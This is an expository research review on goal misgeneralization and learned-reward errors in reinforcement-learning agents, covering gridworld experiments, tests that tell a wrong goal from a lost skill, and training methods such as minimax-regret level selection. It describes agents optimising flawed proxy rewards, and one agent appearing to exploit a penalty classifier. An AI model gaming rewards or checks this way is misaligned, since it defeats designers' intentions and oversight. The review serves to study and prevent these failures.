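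One possible remedy is to ask judges for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) pair each choice with a short explanation, such as "avoids collisions", and train the reward to score trajectories on features related to that explanation. Compared with other methods, the rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate under distribution shift, and policies performed up to twice as well in new tasks. In the corner grid, a judge who said "it reached the tile" would distinguish the tile from the corner without anyone moving the tile.

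### How a small average error becomes a large loss

An agent trained on a learned reward can fail completely even when that reward fits its training data almost perfectly. This happens because the training error weights each cell by how often it appears in the data, while the agent's return depends on where the agent spends its time.

In a hypothetical five-by-five grid with no final state, an agent earns a true reward of 1 for each step in its home cell and 0 anywhere else. The home cell makes up half of the training data, and one remote cell, X, makes up 0.1%. The learned reward is exact except in X, where it is 2 instead of 0, so its average error on the training data is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. If judges compared single steps, only 0.2% of the comparisons would include X, so getting all of them wrong would barely affect test accuracy. But a new agent that optimises the learned reward will go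 to X and stay there, earning a learned reward of 2 per step and a true reward of 0. Once there, it encounters the error at every step, compared with 1 in 1,000 steps in the training data.

Limited feedback can easily cause an error like this. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge has a 27% chance of picking the third option in that one comparison. If that happens, the closest fit to the data raises the third option's reward above the first's without limit, so the agent chooses an option worth 0 because of one comparison out of 1,001.

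With nine comparisons of the first and third options, the chance that the worse one wins most of them is about 7%. However, a grid may have many rarely compared cells. If ten poor cells were each compared once with the best cell, the chance that at least one of them won would be 96%. An ensemble only partly protects against this, because a random resample of a large dataset includes any given comparison about 63% of the time, so on average about three of the five networks would train on the misleading one.

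The loss also depends on how thoroughly the agent optimises the reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using gridworlds of up to 14 × 14 cells and other small environments. They randomly generated pairs of true and imperfect rewards and gradually increased how strongly the agent optimised the imperfect one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return fell from an earlier peak. These rewards were not learned from human or simulated feedback, so the figure does not estimate how often learned rewards fail. The result suggests recording the true return throughout relearning, because an agent that stops training early may get a good true return from a reward that would mislead a more thoroughly trained agent.

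### When a low error is enough

A guarantee is possible if the data cover every cell well enough. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward on the training data. As in the EPIC bound, let K be the largest factor by which a policy visits any cell more often than the data do. The policy's average learned reward per step can then differ from its average true reward by at most K × ε. The new agent's policy has a learned return at least as high as that of the truly best policy, so the true reward it loses per step is at most

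(K for the new agent + K for the best policy) × ε

In the example, K is 1,000 for an agent that stays in X and 2 for one that stays at home. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 per step would require an average error of about 0.0001, one-twentieth of the actual 0.002. If the data covered all 25 cells equally, K would be at most 25 for either policy, and the actual error would be low enough. As with EPIC, the guarantee does not cover a policy that visits a cell missing from the data.

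Collecting more data in the same way also helps eventually, as long as every necessary comparison has some chance of appearing. For the three options, Zhu and colleagues show that the fitted reward converges to the true one as the number of comparisons grows, but that for any fixed number above 500, there is some set of three options for which the fit still has at least a 9% chance of being badly wrong. The designer therefore can't be sure that a large dataset is enough without knowing how rare the rarest necessary comparison is.

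Another approach is to keep the new agent close to the behaviour in the data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy and a reward that correlates with the true one, with correlation r, on the steps the base policy takes. They prove that any policy that takes only steps the base policy sometimes takes satisfies

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

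Each gain is the improvement in average reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's steps, of how often the new policy takes each step divided by how often the base policy does, minus 1.

If the base policy produced the training data in the grid with cell X, the correlation is 0.992. For an agent that stays in X, χ² is 999, the learned gain is 2.98 and the penalty is 3.98, so the theorem allows a true loss of about 1, and the actual loss is 1. For an agent that stays at home, χ² is 1 and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.87. An agent that maximises the learned gain minus the penalty would therefore prefer staying at home to staying in X, although the learned reward alone favours X.

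Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld from Leike and colleagues' suite, in which a robot waters tomatoes. The hand-written reward function also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The base policy had a true score of 5.86, and optimising the flawed reward without a penalty lowered it to 2.35. With the penalty from the theorem, the score was 9.17. A more common penalty, which compares only the actions chosen in each state, gave 6.33, because small changes in action can add up to a large change in where an agent ends up. All the penalised scores are medians over five runs at the best penalty strength, and picking that strength requires the true reward.

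Tien and colleagues had less success with a penalty of this type. They trained a classifier to recognise steps unlike those in the training data and penalised the agent for taking them, but the agent performed worse and appeared to be exploiting the classifier as well. Their classifier stayed fixed while the agent trained, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues kept updating theirs on the agent's latest behaviour, which may explain the different results.

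The designer can also lower the learned reward wherever the data are thin, an approach called pessimism. Ordinary optimisation needs good data on every policy the agent might choose, because overrating even one can lead the agent to choose it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that with pessimism, the agent can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover the others poorly. In the five-by-five grid, pessimism would lower the uncertain value of X, and the agent would choose the well-documented home cell.

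Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on text summaries in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, using another model to judge them against human-written ones. A language model that optimised an ordinary learned reward, with no penalty for departing from the data, won 7.2% of the time. With a pessimistic reward and no penalty, it won 40.8% of the time, and with an ordinary reward and a penalty, 40.2%. The theorem behind the method requires that the network can represent the true reward and that the data cover at least one good policy. If the tile is always in the corner, the data cover no policy for reaching it anywhere else.

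## Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

The mouse that ran to the empty corner of its maze had trained on the correct reward. Langosco and colleagues call this failure "goal misgeneralization", where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for a goal its designer did not intend. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent stops doing anything sensible.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced first a lost skill and then a wrong goal in the same agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following a bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse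 than an agent acting at random, which usually scores about zero. A wrong goal is often more damaging than a lost skill because the agent can still pursue it competently.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

Suppose three agents have trained in the five-by-five grid, always starting in the bottom-left cell with the tile in the top-right. One seeks the tile and one seeks the top-right corner. The third has memorised a route along the left side and the top row, and in any other cell it only steps back and forth. All three score 42 in training.

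To tell a wrong goal from a lost skill, the tester can move the tile, the start or both, and score each walk twice. The true score uses the real reward. The corner score uses the same numbers but treats the top-right cell as the goal. Each entry below gives the true score, then the corner score.

| Level | Seeks the tile | Seeks the corner | Memorised a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 42 / 42 | 42 / 42 | 42 / 42 |
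| Tile moved to bottom right | 46 / −4 | −100 / 42 | −100 / 42 |
| Start moved to bottom right | 46 / 46 | 46 / 46 | −100 / −100 |
| Start moved to bottom right, tile to bottom left | 46 / −4 | −100 / 46 | −100 / −100 |

Moving only the tile shows that two of the agents are faulty but does not distinguish them, because both walk the same route to the same empty corner. Moving only the start exposes the agent that memorised the route, but the agent that seeks the corner still passes. When the tile and the start both move, a low true score with a high corner score indicates a wrong goal. If both scores are low, this indicates a lost skill or a goal that the tester has not thought of.

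Abdel Sadek and colleagues made similar checks before attributing low returns to a wrong goal. They scored their policies on the proxy goal, which they never used in training, and on levels where the two goals agree, to rule out general incompetence. In the keys-and-chests environment, they found a proxy reward hard to define, so they counted keys instead. Test levels have at most three chests to open, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably overvaluing them.

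Measuring a preference also requires a baseline for luck, because an agent can reach an object first by accident. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) put an invisible object in a small maze and found that an agent heading for something else stepped on it first about 20% of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

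### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization has two preconditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when the environment changes, rather than memorize sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy goal for the agent to learn. Neither condition guarantees the failure, but the researchers expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the true goal or gives more frequent signs of progress.

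Their agents trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels of simple video games, so memorised routes cannot explain the results. In CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Adding training levels with the coin or the cheese in other places made both this failure and the one in the corner maze less common.

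A proxy can also be one feature of the goal's appearance, such as its color. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether the agent learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training reward is consistent with either.

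Agents' choices often depended on which colours were offered, so it is misleading to say simply that they prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek shrank the maze to 5 × 5 cells, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to a yellow gem.

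The likely explanation is that agents use different colour channels to detect the yellow line. Each pixel in an image has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green, so either the red or the green channel is enough. An agent that relies on red can see the yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes to the gem. One that relies on green can see both objects and may then choose by shape. Which channel an agent relies on is arbitrary and can change with the seed. This accounts for much of the behaviour but not all of it. An agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

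Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A tester who trains five agents would probably not see such a case.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) got the opposite overall result. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, and agents preferred crosses most strongly. The two studies used different images and training procedures, so neither supports a general rule about what agents notice.

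Langosco and colleagues also used a keys-and-chests maze, with twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in testing. In testing, the agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which needlessly delayed its reward. Sometimes it left a chest unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

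### A policy that disagrees with its own value estimate

PPO, the method that trained these agents, learns both a policy and a critic. The critic predicts the return from each state, and PPO uses these predictions to train the policy. A tester's job would be easier if they could read the agent's goal from the critic.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 CoinRun images taken at different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned a proxy as well. They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or turned back. But the agent went through the wall every time it reached it (n = 114).

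The designer wanted the agent to get the coin, the critic assigned a high value to the end wall, and the policy moved right. A tester who relied on the critic would have noticed a problem but predicted the wrong behaviour. In ordinary levels, "move right" and "go to the end wall" produce the same run because the agent can't pass the wall. Making the wall permeable allowed the two to be told apart.

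### Weighing a goal against a reflex

"Acts capably" and "appears to pursue a goal" leave a lot to the observer's judgement. Langosco and colleagues made them precise with a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, which compares two explanations of the same path. A device follows a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings, such as "turn when you meet a wall". An agent has a goal and usually takes one of the best moves towards it. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

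P(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

where p_agent is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals, and p_device is its probability averaged over many possible rules.

In Orseau and colleagues' gridworld, a device reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell still allow about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. For an agent, the calculation also averages over every possible rate of error.

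The walk up the left side of the five-by-five grid and along the top is short enough to work out by hand:

1. Suppose the goal is the top-right cell. For the first four moves, up and right are equally good, so the chance of choosing up each time is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. After that, right is the only best move.
2. Averaging over error rates multiplies this by 1/9 for eight moves without a mistake. If any of the 25 cells could be the goal, the corner has a prior probability of 1/25. The result is 1/16 × 1/9 × 1/25 = 1/3,600.
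3. For a device, the first move in any new situation has a chance of 1/4. If it makes the same move again in the same situation, the chances rise to 2/5 and then 3/6. Multiplying these over the eight moves gives 1/12,800.
4. Counting only the corner among the possible goals, the probability of an agent is (1/3,600) / (1/3,600 + 1/12,800) = 0.78.

A zigzag that alternates between up and right reaches the corner just as quickly, but the same calculation gives it only 0.18, because "alternate" is a very simple rule. A short walk in an open grid is therefore weak evidence either way. Longer paths from many starting cells are stronger evidence, because a simple rule is less likely to fit them all.

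Langosco and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of path in a 20 × 20 grid. The middle columns give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
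| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Under their formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the true return is low and the agent explanation fits better on average than the device explanation. The path to the goal's old position meets both conditions. The wandering path also has a low return, but the device explanation fits it better, so it counts as a capability failure.

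The researchers scripted all four kinds of path, so the experiment tests the definition rather than trained agents. On the wandering path, for instance, the agent moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the memorised route, which it then followed. Both explanations fit this path badly, but the method only ranks them, so it still selects one. It does so on a difference of about 3 between two large numbers, compared with differences of 15 to 20 for the other paths.

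The result also depends on which goals are considered possible. Some agents in lava world seemed to have lost their skill, pushing against the same wall for a whole episode. If staying in a cell counts as a goal, however, an agent that pushes against the middle of one edge of the five-by-five grid for 50 steps gets a probability of about 0.95 of pursuing a goal, and its apparent goal is the cell where it is stuck. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that the framework does not naturally fit systems of several agents.

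### When success creates the new situation

In the examples so far, the agent faced unfamiliar situations because someone rearranged the level. Shah and colleagues built two gridworlds in which the agent reaches such situations through its own competence.

Monster Gridworld has 14 × 14 cells and starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets +1 for collecting an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so the best plan is to collect shields while any monsters remain and apples once they are gone.

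The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" work about equally well in short episodes. In the 200-step test, agents often destroyed every monster. Those trained on 25 steps then kept collecting useless shields and gathered fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps had seen the grid without monsters and behaved almost the same as the 200-step group.

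No agent earned a reward for picking up a shield, and even the short episodes included some rewards for apples. The agents had the information they needed to learn the right goal, but they could do well without using it. Their error was also partial, since the 25-step agents shifted somewhat towards apples once the monsters had gone.

Tree Gridworld has no separate test at all. The agent learns continuously in a 10 × 10 grid with up to ten trees and earns +1 for each tree it chops down. When n trees remain, the chance that a new one appears is

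r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

The chance is about 0.22 with five trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to leave some trees standing.

At first the agent is so unskilled that chopping better always increases its reward, so its behavior fits a goal of chopping sustainably as well as it fits a goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once it becomes skilled, it clears the trees from most copies of the grid and gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the last few trees alone, and the grids usually hold six to nine trees. In other runs, with the minimum regrowth set to zero, the trees never came back, so the agent could not recover even if it learned from its mistake.

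A tester who only rearranges levels could miss the failures in both gridworlds. Running the trained agent for much longer than its training episodes takes little extra work and would catch the failure in Monster Gridworld.

A habit can also outlast a change of reward. Brown and Young trained some agents to reach one object and then retrained them to reach another. The agents kept some of their preference for the first object's features even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, retraining strengthened the preference for it, and the agents learned to value the new feature much less. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would care more about crosses and less about black than the second stage alone would suggest. Predictions of the final preferences were worse when the first stage was left out, but leaving out only the order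 of the stages made little difference.

### Two definitions

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization differently from Langosco and colleagues. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a task if it already does the task well there without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other task and not with the intended one.

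Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization differs from Langosco and colleagues' mainly in requiring that the agent could have done the right thing. Suppose a faulty sensor hides the tile, and the agent walks efficiently to the empty corner. It gets a low return but appears to pursue a clear goal, so it meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, because no quick tuning would let the agent go straight to a tile it cannot see. Their definition is more useful for deciding on a repair, because it separates an agent that needs a better sensor from one that needs different training.

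Shah and colleagues' account of capability, which depends on how quickly an agent can be retrained to do a task, also suggests an experiment. A tester can briefly retrain the agent with the tile in varied places and train a new agent from scratch on the same levels. If the old agent learns much faster, it probably had the skill already. Shah and colleagues call this account provisional, and "quickly" has no agreed threshold.

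The definition also covers systems trained without rewards. One language model was given ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown values, where it had to ask for each value before answering. When then asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

Both definitions exclude cases where the reward itself is flawed. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores well on it, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

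### Whether the goal is only a description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a high score on a test for goals indicates only that the observer's model fits the system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid without cheese. Every path there is equally good for finding cheese, so aimless wandering fits that goal perfectly.

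They also point out that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In the corner grid, "reach the top-right cell", "get as far as possible from the start" and "go up and right until you can't" all describe the same walk. Looking inside the network doesn't avoid the problem, because whoever trains a classifier to detect goals must first decide which systems have them. The mazes with yellow gems are an example of the problem, since people described the agents as preferring colours when the agents were apparently responding to single colour channels.

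One reply is to accept most of this. Orseau and colleagues already present their probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's prior knowledge. Shah and colleagues say that their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) defends describing systems as if they had beliefs and goals, arguing that this makes it possible to characterise their behaviour precisely without exaggerated philosophical claims.

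Another reply is that some descriptions survive tests that others fail. *Discovering Agents* uses whether something adapts when the effects of its actions change to distinguish agents from things that merely happen to produce an outcome. A rock may be the right size to slow the water in a pipe, but it won't grow if the pipe gets wider. In a gridworld, the tester can block the usual route to the corner. If the agent finds another way there, that gives the corner description some support that following a memorised route would not.

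Brown and Young provide the best evidence that such descriptions can be informative. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and predicted choices with a formula researchers also use for human comparisons. The objects formed 276 pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often for 89.73% of the pairs held out from fitting. The agents had trained to reach one goal object at a time, so the reward did not require consistent choices between two unfamiliar objects. The result comes from one kind of network, with one training run for each sequence of goals.

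The objection is therefore stronger against the way people report the tests than against the tests themselves. "The agent wants the corner" is too vague to check, whereas "the agent goes to the top-right cell from any start, wherever the tile is" gives a prediction for every level, so a tester can find where it fails.

### Looking inside the agent

People who can read a policy directly may find its fault before running it on any test level. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained policies as decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. The case study, which first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), uses DistShift, a grid in which the agent must get around lava to reach a goal that is always in the top-right corner during training.

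The decision tree solved the training level, but it checked only the cells next to the agent. In effect, it kept an empty cell on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. It had no rule for finding the goal. Marton predicted from this that the agent would fail in other layouts, and it got stuck when the goal and the lava moved. Ordinary neural networks had the same fault, which would have been much harder to spot by inspecting them. Retraining on random layouts fixed the tree.

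Marton calls this goal misgeneralization, but capability failure seems a better label. The agent got stuck rather than skilfully reaching the wrong place, and a rule for following walls is one of Orseau and colleagues' examples of a device. The tree showed why the agent failed, but that doesn't determine which label is right.

Large networks need indirect methods. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that received each grid as text and instructions to reach a goal square. Swapping the start and the goal, rotating the grid, or reflecting it made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

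The researchers then removed the door, which left the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association in favour of its instructions.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a blurred map that usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on this decoded map. The model may therefore have had the right goal and enough skill but an inaccurate internal map of the grid, which scores alone cannot reveal.

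The evidence for this is only suggestive. Several moves can be optimal in the same cell, so an inaccurate map will match some wrong moves by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did, at 87% against 82.5%. Editing the model's internal activity changed its choices only when the researchers edited every layer at once. A probe can detect information the model does not use, so an intervention is still needed to confirm that a decoded goal affects behaviour.

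### Failure patterns to test for

Langosco and colleagues named the first four patterns below. The last comes from Shah and colleagues' gridworlds and Brown and Young's retrained agents. For each pattern, the right-hand column gives a change that distinguishes it from the intended goal.

| Pattern | Example | Revealing change |
|---|---|---|
| Place: the agent goes where the goal used to be | The mouse runs to the top-right corner without the cheese | Move the goal, and move the start to rule out a memorised route |
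| Direction: the agent keeps going one way | The CoinRun agent passes through the end wall | Put the goal earlier on the route and let the agent go past the usual end |
| Appearance: the agent follows one visible feature of the goal | The maze agent picks a yellow gem over a red line | Split the goal's features between two objects, and repeat with several colours and seeds |
| Means taken for ends: the agent collects something that was only useful as a step | The mouse gathers more keys than there are chests | Make the useful item plentiful or useless |
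| Habits kept after conditions change: the agent continues what used to pay | The agent collects shields after the monsters have gone | Run longer episodes, remove the reason for the habit, or retrain on a new goal |

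## Choosing training levels so that the right goal is learned

The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels still ignored the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end and no level penalised running there. Varying only the starting cell in the five-by-five grid would fail in the same way, since an agent that seeks the corner would still get a perfect score.

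*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training setting, but pursuing the second has very bad results in some other setting. A training method that guarantees only that the agent is capable and gets the best possible training score may then produce an agent that pursues the second goal. Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't help. The proof doesn't give the probability of this outcome, which depends on which goal the learning method favours.

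### A few levels with the goal out of place

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When just 2% of levels were like this (2,000 in a training set of 100,000), agents went for the coin much more reliably in testing, and larger shares helped further. Because an agent can run into a coin by accident, the researchers also worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end hit the coin slightly more often than that, so they had not ignored it completely.

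In the corner maze, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the top-right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

One possible reason is that an agent loses few points by pursuing the wrong goal when the region is small. Suppose the tile in the five-by-five grid can be in any of the four cells nearest the top-right corner, and an agent always walks to the corner first and then to the tile. Starting from the bottom-left cell, the agent loses 2 points on average and at most 4 by taking this route. If the tile could be anywhere, it could lose 14. The strength of the correction depends on both the number of distinguishing levels and how many points the agent loses in each by pursuing the wrong goal.

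### Lava in unfamiliar grids

Variety in training also matters for skill. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) used random 5 × 5 grids, each with one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching the lava and 0 if it reached neither within 50 steps. In the harder version, it saw only the area around itself and uncovered the map as it moved.

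DQN agents that performed perfectly on their training grids walked into lava on unseen ones, even after training on 1,000 grids. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in similar grids where agents generalised perfectly, but only with 10,000 training environments.

Two remedies were tested. The first averaged the value estimates of nine separately trained networks. The second was a classifier that learned from past steps which moves led into lava. It blocked any move with too high a predicted risk, and the agent then tried its next choice. Both remedies reduced deaths in lava. But with more than 100 training grids, agents with the classifier solved fewer grids than plain DQN agents, possibly because the classifier blocked too many moves.

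In a simplified CoinRun with lava as the only hazard, averaging five agents made no significant difference. The fatal move in the grid comes one step before the lava, whereas in CoinRun the agent commits itself when it jumps, several steps before it lands. Disagreement among the five agents' value estimates still helped predict a fall one step ahead when they had trained on only ten levels. It helped less when they had trained on more levels or when the fall was further ahead.

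Kenton and colleagues drew their training and test grids from the same distribution, so their agents' failures were failures of skill. Averaging several networks or adding a lava classifier would do little about a wrong goal. If nine networks were all trained with the tile in the corner, their average would probably still favour the corner even after the tile was moved, and the classifier would not flag going there.

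### Why ordinary training can neglect rare levels

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can leave the agent with the wrong goal even when some of those levels are distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the true return.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 2% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in the other 98% and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.02. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best average return, it may stop at the policy that pursues the proxy goal.

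Suppose that every deployment level is distinguishing, with C = 0.8. Then, by the definition of C, some policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than 0.8 in each of these levels. The policy that lost at most 0.02 in training can be such a policy.

In general, let ε be the amount by which training may fall short of the best average return, with α and β again the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the best training return pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and has

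true loss in deployment > β × C

This shows that the failure is possible but doesn't show that training will produce it. The learning method might still favour the true goal. The theorem also suggests that longer training should help, because it reduces ε.

### Minimising the worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative is to judge each policy by the mix of levels where it does worst. A second program, called the adversary, chooses a distribution of levels, Λ, to maximise the policy's expected regret, G. Training then looks for the policy that makes this maximum as small as possible:

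min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

This objective is called minimax expected regret. For the policy in the example, the adversary would choose only levels where the policy does badly, however rare they are, so the average regret would rise from at most 0.02 to more than 0.8.

The second theorem guarantees that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε of true return under any distribution of the available levels. This holds because, if the agent can see the whole level, one policy can behave optimally in every level, so the minimum is 0. A policy within 0.02 of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mix of levels the adversary chooses, including the mix used in deployment.

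Conversely, any policy that loses at most ε under every distribution is within ε of the minimum. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee gradually. If the adversary always gets within 0.1 of the highest possible regret, the policy in the example can lose at most 0.12.

An adversary that minimises the agent's return tends to choose levels nobody can solve, such as a maze with the cheese walled off, because those give the lowest returns. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low in those levels, because even the best policy fails, and in easy levels, because the agent succeeds. Regret is highest in levels that are hard but solvable. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary minimise return in the corner maze, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of its selection for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The agents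 failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything. Suppose fog hides whether the tile is on the left or the right in some levels, and the agent gets one try. No policy can reduce the worst-case regret below 0.5 in these levels, so a policy that achieves 0.5 there has the same overall worst-case regret whether it loses 0.4 in every clear level or nothing. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) finds that training against an adversary that chooses levels to maximize regret can stop improving too early, and proposes a refined objective that lets learning continue.

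Regret also doesn't distinguish between failing to help and doing harm. If the best possible score is 50 in one level and 0 in another, an agent that scores 0 in the first and −50 in the second has a regret of 50 in both. But if the score without any agent would have been 0 in each, only the second result is worse than not using the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this criticism of measuring performance against the optimum in general, and proposes using the no-agent score as the threshold for harm. The distinction matters little if training gets the worst-case regret close to 0, but a lot if training falls short.

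### Three mazes and three ways to train

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in their three environments: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. Each is a 13 × 13 maze where each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. In the dish maze, reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets no reward. The researchers also gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to bias it toward the proxy goal.

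They compared three training methods, all starting from the same random mix of levels:

1. Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws a new batch of levels for each update and trains on all of them.
2. Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096. The agent trains only on levels from the store.
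3. ACCEL works like PLR but also makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on. Each copy gets 12 small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting cell, and it enters the store if its regret is high enough.

PLR and ACCEL estimate regret from the agent's average return, which is easy to measure, and the best possible return, which the researchers tried to find in two ways. One used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level, which works in any environment. The other calculated the best possible return exactly. This required only the shortest path in the cheese mazes, but with keys and chests, the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests.

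The highest past return can be a good estimate of the best possible return even if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away, and the agent once reaches it by the shortest route but has an average return of only 0.05. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, that one success gave a return of about 0.98, so the estimated regret is 0.93. If the agent had never found the cheese, the estimated regret would be 0, the same as for a level it had mastered.

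### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

In the corner maze and in keys and chests, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them produced agents that went to the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some still did with smaller shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

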